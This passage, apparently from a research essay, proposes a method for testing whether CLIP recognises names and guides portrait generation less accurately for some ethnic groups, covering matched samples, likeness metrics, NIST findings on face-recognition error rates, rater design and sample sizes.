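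This second objection applies less to the result with the original prompts. CLIP scored pictures with traditional dress clearly higher within each of the cooking, coffee and jogging sets, but not within the soccer or laptop sets. Even in those three sets, the pictures with and without traditional dress came largely from different countries, so the baseline scores of the country names could explain some of the difference.

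A gap of 0.007 is small, but it could matter when software selects or adjusts pictures to raise the CLIP score. If someone steers a portrait with the text "a politician from Egypt" followed by a name, adding traditional dress may raise the score more easily than improving the likeness. If CLIP recognises the name poorly, the country will probably influence the result more. Alsudais used no individuals' names in the prompts, so this is a conjecture.

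### Prompts that companies block

Companies also decide which prompts their generators accept. Alsudais started with 209 countries, but OpenAI's system raised safety flags for every prompt that contained "South Sudan" and later blocked pictures for Sudan and Myanmar. The prompts described harmless activities in the same wording for every country, so the countries' names must have triggered the blocks. Someone who asks for a portrait of a Sudanese politician and mentions the country might therefore get no picture, even if the generator can reproduce the person's face accurately.

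These blocks concern countries and don't show whether filters on the names of public figures are equally uneven. Such filters could also be uneven in the opposite direction. If a company built its list of famous names mainly from English-language sources, the list would probably cover American politicians more fully than equally prominent politicians elsewhere. The generator would then block more portraits of Americans, leaving politicians from other countries less protected against fake pictures.

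Alsudais suspects that some filtering was less visible. For countries with current or recent conflicts, the generators seemed to default to a general picture of the region. Such filtering would be harder to detect than a refusal, because the user still receives a picture and may think it reflects what the generator has learned about the country.

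## How to test for the bias

A direct test needs real photographs of named people from several ethnic groups, portraits generated with CLIP guidance toward the same names, and a judge of likeness other than CLIP. The computing is easy, but it is hard to find people who can fairly be compared and to make sure the judge isn't also biased.

### Choosing the people and photographs

The main model should be an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION data, because researchers can count how many pictures of a person those datasets contain. They can then repeat the tests on OpenAI's CLIP, using the LAION counts as a rough guide to its training data.

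Researchers should match each person in the smallest group with people in the other groups who have the same profession and gender, a similar age and a similar number of captioned training pictures. A difference of up to 20% in the number of pictures seems reasonable, because if a tenfold increase adds 10 points of accuracy, a 20% increase adds only about 0.8 points. Researchers should also record each person's nationality, main language and every English spelling of their name, and add up the pictures found under all spellings. Where possible, they should compare people from one country, such as Asian American and White American actors, so that nationality doesn't explain the result.

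Caption counts need to be checked with a face-recognition model, because a caption that contains a person's name may be about something else. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, the first version of their study of imitation thresholds, rank politicians by how many LAION captions contain their names. John Lewis comes second, behind Barack Obama and ahead of Theresa May, but many of the captions containing "John Lewis" are probably about the British department store, not the American congressman. The study used a face-recognition model to check who was in the pictures, but about a quarter of the pictures were no longer online. This could bias the counts if websites in some countries disappear faster than in others.

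Ten test photographs per person should be enough. They should date from 2023 or later, so that they can't be in the LAION models' training data. Because faces change with age, the time between the training pictures and the test photographs should be similar across groups, as should lighting, resolution, expression and the angle of the head. To collect reference photographs, Verma and colleagues took the first 100 results of an image search, used software to pick out a set of similar faces, and checked the set by hand. The check was needed because, for Miguel Bezos, the software had selected pictures of Jeff Bezos.

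### Stage one: naming real photographs

CLIP picks a name for each cropped photograph from each of three lists of 100 names. One list has the correct name and 99 others from the same ethnic group, sex and approximate age, one has the correct name and 99 from other groups, and one has equal numbers from every group. The people named on each list should have similar numbers of training pictures, so that the test isn't easier for one group than another. Some names tend to score higher than others regardless of who is pictured, so the researchers first subtract each name's average score over photographs of other people.

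The same-group list is the most important, because names reveal a lot about ethnicity. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gave the names and cities of 1,000 American local officials to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, which inferred the race of 90.4% correctly without photographs. About 65% of the officials were White, and the model may have memorised some of them, but CLIP could use similar clues to rule out many names on a mixed list.

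Suppose CLIP picks the right name for 70% of both Korean and White actors when the other names on the list belong to people from other ethnic groups, but for 40% of Korean actors and 60% of White actors when those names belong to people from the actor's own group. The first test shows no bias, and the second shows a gap of 20 percentage points. Both results are worth reporting because a user may have either kind of list.

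When a person's name has several spellings, the main result should use the most common English one, because users are most likely to type it. Results for the other spellings would show how much accuracy depends on the choice of spelling. The researchers should also report how far the correct match scores above the closest wrong one, to distinguish narrow successes from clear ones.

### Stage two: steering one generator

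The researchers now steer StyleGAN2 toward each name with StyleCLIP's search, leaving out the penalty that preserves the starting face. Every search uses the same text template, number of steps and ten starting faces, which should include men and women from all the groups. The researchers don't pick the best-looking result. Five groups of 390 people each require 19,500 searches. StyleCLIP needed a minute and a half per edit in 2021, so at that speed the searches would take about 490 hours on one graphics processor.

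The researchers also compare each portrait's CLIP score with the scores of real photographs of the person, as a first check on whether the name or the generator is causing the problem.

### Stage three: separating the causes

A gap in likeness at stage two could come from the name, CLIP's image encoder, the generator or the search. The researchers separate these causes by replacing the name with easier targets. The table's last column gives invented gaps in likeness between two groups.

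| Target | Scorer | Gap in likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Name | CLIP | 0.15 |
| Real photograph | CLIP's image encoder | 0.07 |
| Real photograph | Face-recognition model | 0.05 |
| Face made by the generator | Face-recognition model | 0.01 |

Replacing the name with a photograph removes 0.08 of the gap, so the name is the largest cause in this example. CLIP's image encoder accounts for another 0.02. The generator has already produced the target in the last row, so the remaining 0.01 comes from the search. The 0.04 difference between the last two rows comes from faces that the generator can't make or can't easily reach.

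This subtraction assumes that the errors are additive, which they may not be. A name that CLIP recognises better won't improve a portrait if the generator can't produce the face. The researchers should also repeat stage two with one part changed at a time. They could use SigLIP instead of CLIP, or a StyleGAN2 trained on equal numbers of faces from each group. If the gap persists with the balanced generator but shrinks with SigLIP, CLIP is the more likely cause.

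A replacement scorer has to pass the name test first. Steering a generator with a model that recognises few people would produce poor portraits of everyone and might make the ethnic gap look small. *VLMs Need Words* left the whole InternVL3.5 family out of its test on faces for a similar reason.

### Measuring likeness and drift

CLIP can't be used to grade these portraits, because the search that produced them has already raised their CLIP scores. A portrait of a typical member of the person's ethnic group can score as high as a good likeness. Another model of the same type is a little better, but it may have learned the same associations from similar web pages. Verma and colleagues avoided CLIP-based measures because these don't reliably distinguish one person's face from another's. In the survey for *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, similarity scores from DINO, an image model trained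 without captions, had a correlation of only 0.107 with people's judgements of identity, compared with 0.142 for CLIP's scores.

A face-recognition model is a better judge, but its raw similarity scores also need adjusting. For each person, the researchers can calculate:

likeness = (g − d) / (s − d)

Here g is the average similarity between the portrait and the person's real photographs, s is the similarity of those photographs to one another, and d is their similarity to photographs of other people of the same group, sex and age. A likeness of 0 means that the portrait is no closer to the person than a stranger from the same group is, and 1 means that it is as close as another real photograph of them. Two people can have the same raw score g but different likenesses. If g is 0.40 and s is 0.70 for both, but d is 0.05 for one and 0.25 for the other, their likenesses are 0.54 and 0.33.

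Each person tested should have the same number of reference photographs. Using only the ten most similar training pictures favours people with many pictures, because the best ten of 10,000 will usually be closer than the best ten of 100. The study of imitation thresholds did this, which was reasonable for its purpose because the generator drew Samuel L. Jackson only as a bald, middle-aged man, although his training pictures varied much more.

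The last measure is the drift in perceived ethnicity:

drift = share of real photographs perceived as the person's group − share of portraits perceived as that group

A positive drift means the portraits have lost some of the person's apparent ethnicity. The researchers should also run real photographs through the generator without CLIP guidance to see how much drift the generator causes by itself.

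Automatic ethnicity labels are risky. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* tested how often the multimodal model LLaVA agreed with FairFace's race labels. With tightly cropped faces, it agreed for 79.6% of White people and 24.3% of Latino people. With more background visible, it agreed for 62.0% and 51.8%. If the framing differs between photograph and portrait, the label could therefore change even when the apparent ethnicity does not. Human labels are safer, and the crop should be the same throughout.

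### Choosing a face-recognition model

Verma and colleagues compared eight face-recognition models on 60 celebrities, using ten photographs of each. The celebrities were split evenly into six groups by skin tone (black, brown or white) and perceived gender. They rejected ArcFace, DeepFace and two versions of FaceNet because these models gave different people's faces much higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. They rejected two versions of GhostFaceNet because photographs of the same person got low similarity scores. InsightFace and Amazon's Rekognition did well on both measures, and they chose InsightFace because it was free.

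The comparison was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish that InsightFace is fair enough for a study of ethnic bias. The reported "false-match rate" and "true-match rate" are really average similarities, and averages can hide large differences in error rates. For example, pairs of strangers might have an average similarity of 0.05 in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in one and 0.15 in the other. If the scores were normally distributed, then at the study's "same person" cut-off of 0.46 the model would wrongly match about one pair in 48,000 in the first group and one in 320 in the second.

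Low similarity between photographs of the same person is also a weak reason to reject a model, because each model has its own scale. The relevant measure is how far those scores lie above the scores for photographs of different people. The groups were based on skin tone, so they may not have separated East Asian people from White people, and a weakness on East Asian faces could have gone unnoticed.

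### NIST's findings on error rates

The best evidence on such weaknesses comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software that developers submit. In its 2019 baseline study, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million pictures of over 8 million people. It has continued to test new algorithms.

A face recognition algorithm can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a missed match), or it can match photographs of two different people (a false match). According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, leading algorithms are very accurate, but most still make more errors for some groups than for others. The differences between groups are much larger for false matches than for missed ones. False matches are generally more common for Asian and African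 faces, for women, and for the old and very young, though there are exceptions.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. When NIST searched a database for people who weren't in it, one algorithm returned a false match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so there were more chances of a false match for East Asian women. After dividing each group's rate by its number of women in the database, the ratio is about 60. Lists of names have the same problem, which is another reason to give every group the same number of rivals.

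*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), reports that at one fixed threshold, a 2023 algorithm falsely matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, so the pattern isn't inevitable.

False matches are the more dangerous error for this study. If CLIP has learned a name poorly, guided generation will probably produce a generic face from the right group. A judge that confuses strangers from that group will accept this face as a likeness, hiding the failure the study is meant to detect.

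According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false-match rates differ between groups even in good portraits, so better photographs would not remove the difference. Missed matches depend strongly on photo quality, and are more likely when photographs of dark-skinned people are underexposed. NIST measures false matches on pairs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth, and researchers should test their judge in the same way. Because they know each person's group, they can also set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false-match rate. A group of 390 people gives 75,855 pairs, enough to estimate a false-match rate of one in 1,000 reasonably well.

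The judge also has to work on generated faces. Grother warns that very small pictures can make different people look alike to an algorithm, and that turned heads increase both kinds of error. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, FaceNet was usually less accurate on generated faces than on real ones, often noticeably so when both faces came from the same group. A good check is to generate portraits of invented people and see how often the judge matches them to public figures.

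### Raters who know the person

Software now compares unfamiliar faces more accurately than people do, especially when the faces are from a group those people seldom see. According to Grother, people may still do better with faces they know well. An American who has never heard of a Korean actor is therefore a poor judge of the actor's portrait, while a fan may notice at once that something is wrong.

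For each public figure, the raters should be people who can name them from a real photograph. The raters then see a generated portrait without a name and choose who it shows from ten people of the same ethnic group, sex and age, or answer "none of these". With the easier question "Does this look like her?", raters might say yes just because the age and ethnicity fit.

If raters are chosen because they know the figures, different people will judge each group, and some might be stricter than others. Mixing in real photographs of the figures and portraits of strangers would show whether they are. If Korean raters recognise 95% of the real photographs and wrongly name 5% of the strangers, and the raters for White Americans have similar rates, the two sets of raters' other answers are comparable.

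Psychologists have also found that people recognise faces from their own racial group better. The survey in *Limitations of Face Image Generation* seemed to contradict this, but its raters compared an original picture with an edited one, which doesn't require knowing the person. Each rater judged 21 pairs for $3.50. At that price, five ratings for one portrait of each of 1,950 people would cost about $1,600. Finding people who know the less famous figures would probably cost more than the ratings.

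### How many people the study needs

Suppose CLIP names 60% of one group correctly and 50% of another. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.5 and p is their average, 0.55. The square brackets come to about 1.97, its square is about 3.9, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 390. The number rises steeply as the gap gets smaller:

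| Accuracy in the two groups | People per group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 60% and 50% | 390 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,600 |

These are numbers of people, not photographs. If CLIP knows a person's face and name, it will probably get most of that person's photographs right. With m photographs per person and a correlation of r between the results for one person's photographs, the photographs are worth only this many independent ones:

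effective number = number of photographs / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If scores for photographs of the same person have a correlation (r) of 0.8, ten photographs each of 39 people give about as much information as 48 independent photographs. One photograph each of 390 people gives 390 independent photographs, and using ten of each person raises that only to the equivalent of about 476.

A study that compares all ten pairs of five groups also needs a stricter standard for each comparison, because each of the ten tests could give a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk by ten raises the requirement to roughly 650 people per group. Measuring the lead instead of counting right and wrong answers would reduce the number needed. For a single comparison, a study could detect the gap between 60% and 50% with about 245 people per group instead of 390, if the leads have the same bell-shaped distribution in both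 groups apart from their averages.

### Separating image count from ethnicity

Matching will never be perfect, so the analysis should also adjust for the remaining differences. For photographs of person i, a suitable regression is:

log-odds of a correct name = β₀ + β₁ × L + β₂ × G + β₃ × L × G + other traits + uᵢ

L is log₁₀(number of training pictures / 300). G is 1 for the group under study and 0 for the comparison group. The other traits include profession, gender, age and photo quality. The term uᵢ allows for people who are unusually easy or hard for CLIP to name, so the regression doesn't treat ten photographs of one person as ten people. Grother uses the same kind of model for repeated scans of one person's eye. People with no training pictures need a separate analysis, because zero has no logarithm.

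β₂ gives the ethnic gap between people who each have 300 pictures. A value of −0.41 would lower the odds by a third, for example from 60% accuracy to 50%. β₃ shows whether additional pictures help one group less than the other. If β₂ is close to zero but β₃ is clearly negative, the groups start level at 300 pictures and drift apart as people become more famous.

For the guided portraits, the regression's outcome is likeness instead of whether CLIP picks the correct name. Researchers can then add CLIP's lead on each person's real photographs as a predictor. If the ethnic gap in likeness nearly disappears, poor name recognition probably explains most of it. If the gap hardly changes, the generator or the search is the more likely cause.

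### Does matching on fame hide the harm?

Matching people on their number of training pictures could remove the disadvantage the study is meant to find. For example, White ministers might have 1,000 captioned pictures each and equally prominent Asian ministers 250. If accuracy rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in pictures, CLIP will be 6 points worse at naming the Asian ministers. A study that compares only people with equal numbers of pictures will miss this gap, which will still affect anyone who uses CLIP on a photograph of the cabinet.

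The matched comparison is still useful because it tests whether CLIP learns equally well from equal numbers of pictures. If the gap disappears after matching, developers need more captioned pictures of the disadvantaged group, but if it remains, more pictures alone may not be enough.

Matching people by their number of pictures can also pair people who differ in prominence. An Asian politician with 1,000 English-captioned pictures may be a world-famous head of government, while a White American politician with 1,000 may be a little-known member of Congress. The test would then compare one group's most prominent members with another group's average members.

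A better main comparison matches people on their prominence outside the training data, such as the office they hold or the size of the audience for their films. Wikipedia page views are useful if they cover all languages, since English views alone would understate many people's fame. Researchers can first report the gap between equally prominent people, which is the better measure of harm to them. They can then show how much of the gap remains after adjusting for the number of training pictures, which helps explain it.

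If discrimination keeps members of a group from becoming senators or film stars, even this comparison leaves those people out, because it samples only people who are already famous. That discrimination is unjust, but a test of CLIP can't measure it.

### A cheaper start

Before assembling a sample of 2,000 people, researchers could start with the lists of celebrities and politicians that Verma and colleagues published with their code and data. The lists cover a wide range of fame, with 124 of the celebrities and 195 of the politicians having 500 captions or fewer. Researchers could label the names by ethnicity, gather recent photographs and run stage one without training or steering anything. They could also use the existing likeness scores to run a first regression for Stable Diffusion.

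The celebrity names come from two entertainment websites, PopSugar and Celeb Answers, and may include few people from some groups. The politicians come from all over the world, so their ethnicity largely coincides with their nationality. Comparing Narendra Modi and Xi Jinping with Angela Merkel, for example, can't separate the effects of ethnicity and nationality. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* used a dataset by Lee and Velez that would avoid this problem, because it contains American local officials with verified race labels. But many of these officials probably have so few captioned pictures that CLIP can't name them, whatever their ethnicity.

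Another option is VGGFace2, which has many photographs of each person. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) describes VMER, an extension that adds four ethnicity labels to part of it. When simple classifiers were trained on image embeddings to predict these labels, the best model reached 95.8% accuracy, and CLIP and OpenCLIP gave competitive results. The labels could be reused, but CLIP may have been trained on some of the photographs.

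With such small samples, these tests could reliably detect only large gaps. The *NAMESAKES* dataset has enough White and Black people to detect a gap in name accuracy of about 17 points with 80% power. *LiteEmbed* tested CLIP on 50 Korean celebrities, who could be compared with 50 equally famous White ones, but that comparison would reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more. A gap that large would be a strong reason to run the full study. Finding no significant gap would prove little, because the test could easily miss a difference of 10 points.
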